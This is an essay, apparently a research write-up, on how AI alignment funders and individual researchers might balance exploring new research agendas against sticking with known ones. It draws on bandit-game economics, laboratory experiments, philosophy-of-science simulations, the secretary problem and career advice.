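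Poor results across the whole list are another reason to search more widely. Hogg describes two theories of the universe, one of which fits the observations better than the other, although neither fits them well. A third theory might fit better than both. Similarly, if every agenda on a funder's list keeps doing worse than predicted, the funder has more reason to look for new agendas than to move money to the least disappointing one.

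## Several funders and the incentive to let others explore

A funder that tries agenda B alone pays the whole cost of finding out whether B is good. If several funders can see each other's results, each can learn the answer while another pays. Each would then rather stay with agenda A and wait, which economists call free-riding, so together they may explore B too slowly or give up on it too early.

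### Four funders and one uncertain agenda

The breakthrough model used to find one funder's cut-off belief comes from a game by Keller and colleagues, in which several players each have a safe option and a risky one. The risky option is good for all the players or for none, and everyone sees the others' choices and results. One player's success doesn't reduce another's payoff, so the players affect each other only through information.

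This example has four funders, each with one unit of effort a year and the same two agendas as the single funder in that model. If B is good, it again produces a breakthrough every two years of work on average (λ = 0.5). The interest and hazard rates add up to r = 25%, so the extra income after a breakthrough is worth 3/0.25 = 12 to each funder.

With p for the probability that B is good, B pays 4p a year on average, and the chance of a breakthrough is worth 0.5p × 12 = 6p to each funder. A funder that counts only its own gain should therefore stop when 4p + 6p = 1, at the 10% found earlier. If the four count everyone's gain, the breakthrough term is four times as large, and they should stop when 4p + 24p = 1, at 3.6%. For N funders, with s for the safe payoff, g for the payoff of a good risky option and μ = r/λ, the cooperative cut-off is:

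p = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs)

At a belief of 5%, for example, more work on B brings the funder 0.5 for each 1 that it gives up, and brings the other three funders a total of 0.9. The combined return of 1.4 makes the work worth doing for the four funders as a group, but not for the one that has to fund it.

The total effort before giving up depends only on how far the odds against B have to rise from their starting value of 4 to 1. Cooperating funders continue until the odds reach 27 to 1, which takes ln(27/4)/0.5 = 3.8 agenda-years without a breakthrough. Funders that stop when the probability that B is good falls to 10%, or odds of 9 to 1 against, put in only ln(9/4)/0.5 = 1.6 agenda-years. Their chance of abandoning a good B is 44%, compared with 15% under cooperation.

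Keller and colleagues show that self-interested funders stop working on B when the belief falls to 10%, however many funders there are, if they all follow the same plan and respond only to the current belief. The four funders also reach that point very slowly. Each begins by putting 29% of its effort into B and reduces that share as the belief falls. In the first year without a breakthrough, the four together do about half a unit of work on B, half as much as one funder would do alone.

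Taking turns works better. One funder works on B while the others stay with A, and then they swap. If the number of turns is limited, the funder that takes the last one stops at 10%. With an unlimited number of ever shorter turns, the group can come close to the efficient 3.8 agenda-years. A funder that skips its turn leaves the belief too high for the next funder to start, so it loses the information that the others would have produced. Grant-makers that set budgets once a year could not follow such a schedule, and even in the model the group learns too slowly.

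### Encouragement and threats

In a 1999 study of a similar game, Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris found an effect that counters free-riding. A player may explore past the point where it would stop alone, because a good result would encourage others to explore too, and it could then learn from them. Keller and colleagues explain that their game lacks this encouragement effect because a breakthrough proves that B is good, so the funder that achieves it has nothing left to learn from the others.

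Research results are usually less conclusive, which leaves more room for encouragement. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) gives an example with inconclusive evidence in which a lone player stops exploring when their belief falls to 45%. Five players who respond only to the current belief continue until it falls to 40%, although it would be efficient to continue to 27%.

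Funders can do even better if they also respond to each other's past behaviour. For example, they could all agree to work on B and to stop for good if any of them drops out. A funder that free-rides would then learn nothing more from the others. Hörner and colleagues prove that such threats can produce the full cooperative outcome when evidence arrives gradually and funders can adjust their effort often enough.

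With conclusive breakthroughs, the threat works only until the belief falls to 10%. Close to the stopping point, the funders will soon give up anyway unless there is a breakthrough, and if there is one, they will all want to work on B, regardless of who dropped out earlier. The best they can do is work on B full-time until the belief reaches 10%, which takes five months instead of 1.6 years.

| Arrangement | Cut-off belief | Agenda-years on B without a breakthrough | Time taken | Average value per funder per year |
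|---|---|---|---|---|
| One funder alone | 10% | 1.6 | 1.6 years | 1.16 |
| Four funders, same plan, responding only to beliefs | 10% | 1.6 | Effort dwindles without quite ending | 1.18 |
| Four funders, with threats | 10% | 1.6 | 5 months | 1.28 |
| Four funders cooperating | 3.6% | 3.8 | 11 months | 1.36 |

In the second row, each funder gains almost nothing from having three others to learn from. Threats recover about half of the loss, mainly by speeding up the work.

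### Laboratory tests

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) tested the game with 100 people in Sydney, in groups of two or three. A safe option paid 10 points a second. A risky option had a 50% chance of being good. If it was good, it paid an average of 25 points a second, in rare large sums. In some groups the risky option was good for everyone or for no one. In the control groups each member's risky option was good or bad independently, so there was nothing to learn from the others.

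| Measure | Pairs, shared quality | Pairs, independent quality | Threes, shared quality | Threes, independent quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on the risky option where theory predicts free-riding | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time with exactly one member exploring | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Switches per player per game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Average payoff | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

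People explored less when they could learn from others but still earned more, although the earnings difference for pairs could be due to chance. They switched often and had long spells with a single explorer, which looks more like turn-taking than like the best arrangement with threats, in which everyone explores together and then stops.

Some of the drop in effort may not have been strategic. Players with shared quality also explored less at the start, when the risky option was the better choice whatever the others did. Once free-riding made sense, the gap widened significantly among pairs but not among groups of three.

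Brütt (2025), in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, found much more cooperation. The 384 students in the experiment worked in pairs that changed every round. In the main version, both partners could invest over two stages in the same project, which had a 50% chance of being good. A success paid each partner €13, whoever had invested, but each paid for their own investment.

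Theory predicts that people will invest less if their partner can see how much they invest. When a large investment fails, a partner who saw it becomes more pessimistic about the project and invests less in the second stage. Self-interested players should therefore invest 10% of their first-stage budget if investments are visible and 34% if they are hidden. The students invested 71% when investments were visible and 61% when they were hidden. Both figures are far above the predictions, though the difference between them is only borderline significant.

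The students' stated beliefs moved in the right direction, so they understood that failure would discourage their partners. Brütt suggests that they were leading by example and that visible effort helped them settle on a norm of investing a lot. They may also have been short-sighted, since someone who cared only about the first stage would have invested 81%.

Players in Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment gained only information from each other, whereas partners in Brütt's experiment shared the prize. Charities that want the same outcome are more like Brütt's teams, and competing companies are more like Hoelzemann and Klein's groups. Neither experiment involved professional funders or decisions lasting years.

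### Communities of scientists

A group can also explore too little even when nobody free-rides. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who always work on the theory they currently think is best and see the results of the colleagues they are connected to. If everyone sees the same unlucky early result, they may all abandon the better theory, and then nobody gathers the evidence that could correct the mistake. In Zollman's models, less connected communities reach the right conclusion more often, though more slowly.

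*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) reviews this work. "Transient diversity" means that scientists pursue different theories for long enough to test them all properly, and then agree. Zollman's example of a failure is research on stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren did not overturn that view until the 1980s.

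In Kummerfeld and Zollman's (2015) model, scientists can spend some of their time on theories they think are inferior. The community does better if they do, but each scientist would rather leave this work to others, as in Keller and colleagues' game. Kummerfeld and Zollman see this as a reason for funding bodies to support exploratory research.

Later work gives less support for limiting communication. According to Wu and O'Connor, Rosenstock and colleagues (2017) found that restricting communication helps mainly with difficult problems, and that it wastes a lot of effort by keeping useful data from people. Experiments with real groups have had conflicting results. In one, teams of six whose members all saw every innovation failed to reach the most advanced technologies, and less connected teams were much more likely to succeed. Another found that poorly connected groups generally did worse.

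How scientists choose what to work on may matter more than how much they talk. In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues simulated scientists who shift their beliefs towards those of colleagues who disagree with them. These shifts harmed groups in which everyone worked on the hypothesis they thought most likely to succeed, but not groups whose members explored. A funder could therefore let researchers share everything, as long as it pays some of them to keep testing the alternatives.

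### Credit for being first

Ambition can also spread researchers across different approaches. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens argued that scientists who want credit may choose a less promising approach because fewer people are working on it.

Suppose one approach has a 60% chance of success and another has 30%, however many people work on each, and everyone on a successful approach is equally likely to get the credit. If ten researchers all choose the first approach, each has a 6% chance of credit. The first to switch to the second approach has a 30% chance. Researchers stop switching when seven are on the first approach and three are on the second. If the approaches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 60% to 72%.

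Credit would have to be very valuable to eliminate the free-riding in the four-funder game. One funder would keep working on B alone until the belief reaches 3.6% only if the first breakthrough brought it credit worth 36. This equals the breakthrough's value to the other three funders, who would otherwise get it without contributing.

*The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor 2019) uses a simulation of 100 laboratories to show that credit may also favour safe research over time. Laboratories with the most credit are the most likely to train the heads of new ones. This can favour risky research, because the few risky laboratories that succeed earn so much credit that they train a disproportionate share of the new heads. But if their students cannot repeat that success, cautious laboratories gradually take over. A funder that wants more work like agenda B may therefore need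 to keep supporting new risky projects rather than rely on past winners to produce them.

### The funders of alignment research

Funders of AI alignment differ in what they gain from a success. An AI company benefits commercially from a method that makes its own models more reliable, and it can also use methods that others publish, so its position resembles that of a player in Keller and colleagues' game.

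Philanthropic and government funders mostly want AI to be safe, whoever makes it so. A funder that valued the others' successes as much as its own would work on B until the belief reached 3.6%, without any threats. Such funders can still coordinate badly, for example if each assumes that another will pay for B. They may also want successes of their own to show donors or ministers, which would bring back some of the incentive to free-ride.

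The size of the largest funder also matters. A funder that controlled three of the four units of effort would receive most of the benefit of exploring. Even without help, it would explore until the belief fell to 4.5%, or for 3.3 agenda-years, compared with the efficient 3.8. Philanthropic funding is somewhat like this, since Coefficient Giving committed more than five times as much in 2025 as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round distributed in 2026.

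The drawback of a single funder is that it acts on a single set of beliefs. If it gave B a 4% chance of success, it would never start work on B. In that case, smaller funders with different views are valuable even if their judgement is no better. A funder with one unit a year would keep working on B alone for 2.7 years if it initially gave B a 30% chance, compared with 1.6 years if it initially gave B a 20% chance. Optimism can therefore make up for part of the free-riding, much as stubborn scientists help their communities in some of Zollman's models.

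Alignment already has some of this variety. For example, AI control and iterative alignment start from opposite assumptions, and AE Studio supports neglected approaches. If each of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve recommenders had an independent 10% chance of favouring an agenda like B, and one supporter were enough, B would have a 72% chance of a grant. The real chance is probably lower, because people who read the same papers and know each other will agree more often than independent recommenders would.

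Funders and researchers share their results unevenly. Other teams could learn from Google DeepMind's disappointing findings on sparse autoencoders, but outsiders do not know which ideas AE Studio has dropped. Companies can also keep their findings private while reading everyone else's. Wu and O'Connor describe a model in which a small group that does this reaches the truth more often than the rest. The others have less evidence, so they spend longer testing poor options, and the secretive group learns from their mistakes.

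### Dividing the work, matching grants and publishing failures

Wu and O'Connor favour using funding bodies to coordinate exploration. The funders would give most of their money to the most promising approaches and the rest to the others. Researchers who take on the less promising work are less likely to earn credit from it, so Wu and O'Connor suggest compensating them and protecting their laboratories with long-term grants.

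Such a plan requires some agreement about which approaches are promising, and alignment funders often disagree. Wu and O'Connor suggest a lottery when reviewers disagree. The funder rejects clearly weak proposals, then draws at random from the rest, perhaps giving better odds to those it prefers. Funders could also agree only on who will fund which agenda. Each could then keep its own beliefs about which agendas are promising, and none would wrongly assume that someone else was funding B.

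A study that no funder would run alone can be worthwhile if several share the effort. Suppose the standard pilot of B has just come back negative, which lowers the belief from 20% to about 8%. Four funders each have 100 units of effort left. A second pilot, with errors independent of the first, would take 10 units and raise the return on each later unit by 0.07 on average. A funder that ran it alone would expect 90 × 1.07 = 96, less than the 100 it could get from A. If all four shared the effort, they would expect 390 × 1.07 = 417 between them, compared with 400 from A.

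A one-to-one match would also be enough. Each funder would pay for half of the second pilot and expect about 101.6. The UK's Alignment Project already pools money from several kinds of backer, which reduces the incentive for each to wait for the others. But pooling does not ensure that the money goes to exploration, because the backers may find it easiest to agree on familiar work.

Publishing failures prevents waste, but it can also end exploration too early. If the first funder kept its negative result secret, the other three would still give B a 20% chance, and each would run its own pilot. If they kept their results secret too, the four funders would expect a total of about 389. If the first funder published, all four would choose A and get a total of 400. They would reach 417 only if they also agreed to share the cost of a second pilot. Without such an agreement, one misleading negative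 result could end work on a good agenda, as the 1954 study did for research on bacteria and ulcers. A funder that publishes a failure can reduce this risk by offering to help pay for an independent repeat.

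## How individual AI safety researchers choose what to work on

A funder can spread its money across several agendas, but a researcher usually has time for only one or two. The researcher also has to consider personal fit, or how well they would do the work. An excellent agenda can be a poor choice for someone who lacks the mathematics it requires or dislikes running the experiments it involves.

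Suppose a researcher works on agenda A, which is worth 1 a year, and is considering a move to agenda B. B has a 20% chance of being good, as before, and the researcher has an independent 50% chance of being suited to it. They would produce 4 a year on B if both were true and nothing otherwise, so the move has a 10% chance of success.

If a year on B produces nothing, the researcher can't tell whether the agenda or their own fit was the problem. The probability that B is good falls from 20% to 11%, and the probability that they are suited to it falls only from 50% to 44%. They should leave B in either case, but they should move to another agenda that uses B's methods only if they were good at those methods.

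Switching also takes time, because people have to learn new methods and find new colleagues. With ten years left and instant switching, trying B for a year yields 12.1 on average, compared with 10 from staying with A. If each move takes half a year, the average falls to 11.0. If each takes a full year, it falls to 9.9, and the researcher should stay with A.

### The secretary problem and the 37% rule

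A popular rule is to spend the first 37% of a search looking without choosing anything. It comes from the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews n applicants in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The employer can rank the applicants seen so far but knows nothing else about them, and succeeds only by hiring the best of all n.

The best policy is to reject the first r applicants and then hire the first one who is better than everyone before. The best applicant is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance of being number j is 1/n. If j is greater than r, the employer reaches and hires this applicant only if the best of the previous j − 1 was among the first r, which has a probability of r/(j − 1). The total chance of success is therefore:

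P(r) = (1/n) × Σ r/(j − 1), for j from r + 1 to n

When n is large and x = r/n is the share rejected at the start, this is close to:

P(x) = −x ln x

The slope of this curve, −ln x − 1, is zero when x = 1/e, or about 37%. The chance of success there is also 1/e, so even the best policy fails 63% of the time. In 37% of cases, the best applicant is among those rejected at the start, and the employer has to take the last applicant, regardless of quality.

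The assumptions suit careers badly, and changing them can change the answer a lot:

- **Only the best counts.** A good second choice is usually worth nearly as much. If 100 options have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, rejecting the first 37 gives an average value of 0.80. Rejecting only nine gives 0.905, the highest possible with this kind of rule.
- **Looking costs nothing.** If finding the best option is worth only as much as the time left to work on it, the share to reject falls from 37% to 20%.
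- **The searcher sees only ranks.** Someone who could score each option exactly, and knew how the scores were distributed, could find the best one about 58% of the time.
- **The searcher can't go back.** If returning to an earlier option were free, and looking still cost nothing, the searcher could try everything and then choose the best.

In Weitzman's model, the searcher can return to earlier options but each trial has a cost, so they don't need to start by automatically rejecting options. Suppose values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each trial costs 0.02. The reservation price is 0.8, so the searcher should stop at the first option worth more than that, even if it is the first one they try. With plenty of options, this takes five trials on average.

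Research careers fall between these models. Someone who tries a new agenda for a year can often return to the old one, but 80,000 Hours' *Career exploration* warns that people who try something else after a PhD find it hard to re-enter academia.

### What advisers and senior researchers recommend

In *Career exploration*, first published in September 2021, the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours recommends making exploration a top priority for 5–20% of a career, or two to eight years. It accepts that being able to return to earlier options is a reason to explore for longer than the 37% rule suggests, but thinks the drawbacks of exploring and the value of good second choices probably outweigh this.

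80,000 Hours usually recommends starting by ranking career paths by how good each would be if it went unusually well, for example in the best 10% of scenarios. The person then tries one of the top paths, continues if it is going well, and otherwise moves to the next. This resembles an upper-confidence-bound rule. 80,000 Hours adds that people need a backup plan and should take more care in fields where a failed attempt could set back everyone else.

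80,000 Hours also thinks people tend to stay too long in work that is going only moderately well. It cites an experiment in which the economist Steven Levitt had 22,500 people flip a coin when they couldn't decide whether to change something in their lives. Those who made an important change became 2.2 points happier on a ten-point scale. 80,000 Hours would not be surprised if a replication found a smaller effect. Happiness is also a weak guide to how useful someone's research is.

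80,000 Hours has changed its advice as AI has progressed. In April 2025, it asked readers of *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) to consider whether to choose work that produces results sooner. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), which 80,000 Hours recorded on 7 May 2026, its co-founder Benjamin Todd described three scenarios, in which AI could automate AI research within a couple of years, in the early 2030s, or only after a plateau of perhaps several decades.

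Todd said exploring and building skills is more useful over a longer horizon, but most people shouldn't think "it's three years or nothing". Todd suggested that younger people should generally plan for the middle scenario, because they could have much more influence after some years of experience. Established people have less to gain from further preparation, so they can concentrate on the shortest scenario. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast released later that month, Todd recommended that everyone plan over at least five to ten years.

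Alignment researchers offer more specific advice on trying work before committing to it. Neel Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, updated in September 2025, suggests spending up to a month on the basics, then doing practice projects of one to five days. The learner then does research sprints of one or two weeks and continues the best one. This tests projects and personal fit in little time, but only within interpretability. One reader asked how long to spend comparing research agendas first, since all the later steps depend on that choice.

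*How to succeed as an early-stage researcher* argues that early-stage researchers don't yet know what is impactful, so they should respond to feedback from people they respect and be willing to change direction quickly. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023) suggests that, in some cases of doubt, people keep going until even a string of successes doesn't make them excited about the work, and then probably change direction.

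In *How I select alignment research projects* (2024), Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, favours starting from existing research agendas. Perez presents this as a personal approach and later added that it is controversial among alignment researchers. Perez thinks some promising agendas get too little work, and that one person working quickly and well could double the amount of good work on one of them. Someone who finds the existing agendas unpromising, or thinks they already get too much attention, should choose differently. The approach therefore depends on a judgement about the agendas that a newcomer may not be able to make.

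### Finding out early that a project will fail

A researcher can also explore in less time by changing the order of work within a project. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) recommends starting with the parts that provide the most information per unit of time. People often start with the easiest parts instead and find out late that the project won't work.

Suppose a project succeeds only if two independent parts both work. They take times t₁ and t₂ and have probabilities q₁ and q₂ of failing. Starting with the first part takes t₁ + (1 − q₁)t₂ on average, because the researcher does the second only if the first works. Starting with the second takes t₂ + (1 − q₂)t₁. The first part should therefore come first if:

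q₁/t₁ > q₂/t₂

The same rule works for any number of parts. Suppose someone wants to build a detector for deception in AI models. Writing the software takes one week and has a 5% chance of failing, which is a failure rate of 5% per week. Collecting the data takes four weeks and has a 10% chance of failing, or 2.5% per week. Showing that the method can detect deception at all takes three weeks and has a 60% chance of failing, or 20% per week.

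| Order | Average time per attempt | Average time per successful project |
|---|---|---|
| Safest part first: software, data, detection | 7.4 weeks | 21.5 weeks |
| Quickest part first: software, detection, data | 5.4 weeks | 15.7 weeks |
| Highest failure rate first: detection, software, data | 4.9 weeks | 14.4 weeks |

The chance of success is 34% in any order, but a researcher who runs one such project after another will complete about 1.5 times as many by starting each one with detection rather than with the safest part.

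Steinhardt made little progress for over a year before adopting the method, and afterwards completed a project every four months on average. Other changes also contributed, and one person's experience can't show how much the method would help someone else. Steinhardt also warns against confusing an approach with one way of carrying it out. If the first detector fails, a different design might still work, so the researcher should consider whether the test has ruled out the whole approach or only that design.

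### The pivot penalty and hot streaks

Two large studies of research careers appear to support opposite advice about changing topics. A 2025 *Nature* paper by Ryan Hill and colleagues used the journals cited in new work to measure how far researchers had moved from their earlier work. The study covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. The impact of the work fell steeply when researchers changed fields. This "pivot penalty" appeared across fields and career stages, and it has grown over time.

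A penalty of this kind could easily reverse the choice between A and B. If the researcher has ten years left and each move takes half a year, trying B is worthwhile only if moving permanently reduces the value of their work on B by less than about 26%. A temporary penalty would matter less, and the penalty may fade as the researcher becomes familiar with the new field.

The study can't show that moving causes the whole decline. Researchers choose when to move, and some may move because their earlier work has stopped going well. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of the research, suggests other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. It also argues that the study includes too little about the benefits of changing direction.

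Hot streaks are periods in which someone produces several unusually successful works close together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Hot streaks in artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, found that they begin at random points in a person's sequence of works. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, looked for what people did just before and during them. They studied 20,040 scientists, 2,128 artists and 4,337 film directors, and measured how widely each person's work was spread:

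H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n

Here pᵢ is the share of a person's n works that belong to topic i. H is 0 if all the works share one topic and 1 if each has a different topic. For John Fenn, who shared the 2002 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, H fell from 0.55 before his hot streak to 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on a single technique for analysing large molecules.

Scientists were 19.2% more likely than the baseline to begin a hot streak when they shifted from a period of exploration to a period of focus (a 10% chance would become about 12%). The increase was 20.5% for artists and 13.8% for directors. The chance was below the baseline for exploration without later focus and for focus without earlier exploration. The topic that scientists eventually focused on was less likely to be the most cited or most popular of those they had explored, so early attention may be a poor guide to which topic to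 keep.

Liu and colleagues call the effect modest and the evidence correlational. Northwestern University's press release, *What was really the secret behind Van Gogh’s success* (2021), says more strongly that hot streaks "directly result" from exploration followed by focus. Causation could partly run the other way, because someone who has just made a breakthrough has good reason to keep working on it. The sample also includes only people with fairly long careers, so it leaves out anyone who explored, found nothing and quit.

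The two studies are compatible. A scientist could publish weaker papers while exploring and stronger ones after settling on a topic, much as trying B lowers the expected return in the first year. But neither study shows that an individual researcher would do better by exploring more.

### When the field's interests differ from the researcher's

Suppose 100 researchers can each choose between a safe project worth 1 and a long shot with an independent 10% chance of being worth 13. If they all choose long shots, the expected total is 130 instead of 100, and there is only a 21% chance that the total falls below 100. But each researcher has a 90% chance of producing nothing, so someone who needs a publication to get their next job may reasonably choose the safe project. Like funders, researchers are also tempted to free-ride.

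The pivot penalty creates a similar conflict, since a researcher who changes fields may lose citations while the new field gains a different perspective. The *Nature* editorial that Academica summarises argues that research institutions should encourage and reward such moves.

Tools can also benefit individual researchers while narrowing what their field studies. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes an analysis of 41 million papers by James Evans and colleagues. Researchers who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't, and their careers advanced faster, but the tools favoured established fields over new ideas. Researchers who use AI may also differ from others in other ways, so the tools may not account for all of their advantage.

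Working on a neglected agenda can be good for both the field and the researcher's career if the agenda grows. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda explained that someone who joins a small, fast-growing field can quickly become one of its most experienced people. Nanda attributed this success mostly to luck, and people who joined agendas that never grew are less likely to be interviewed about their experience.

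### Five expected years or twenty

The table compares four plans for a researcher now working on A. It assumes a constant hazard rate, half a year for each move between agendas, and no output while the researcher is moving, testing or retraining.

| Plan | Five expected years | Twenty expected years |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with A | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Move to B and return after a year if it fails | 4.8 | 24.1 |
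| Spend two months testing B, and move only if the test succeeds | 6.1 | 25.6 |
| Retrain for a year to become 20% more productive at A | 4.9 | 22.8 |

Every alternative is better than staying with A with twenty expected years, but only the two-month test is better with five. The figures assume that the test settles whether B is good and whether the researcher is suited to it, and two months may not be long enough for that. A test that missed half of the successful moves would still be worth 5.5 with five expected years, as long as it never gave a false positive.

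The value of retraining over a short horizon depends heavily on how much it raises productivity. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive takes roughly four or five years to make up for the lost work. Counting the training year, it takes six. With an expected horizon of five years, the training has to raise productivity by at least 22%, and with twenty years, by only 5%. Todd thinks many people could gain more than 20%, for example by retraining in machine learning.

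A researcher who expects to have five years to work should therefore use the skills they already have, test alternatives in weeks rather than years, and switch only if the expected gain is large. A researcher who expects to have twenty has time for a doctorate or a year on an unfamiliar agenda, and time to recover if it fails.

A student may have reason to prepare for later even if work is expected to matter for only five more years. There is then a 14% chance that work will still matter in ten years, so a year of work then would have to achieve about 7.4 times as much as a year now to have the same expected value. With twenty expected years, it would have to achieve only about 1.6 times as much. Todd guesses that ten years of experience in government could make a new graduate 10 or even 100 times more able to help. An experienced alignment researcher is unlikely to improve that much, so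 has less reason to wait.
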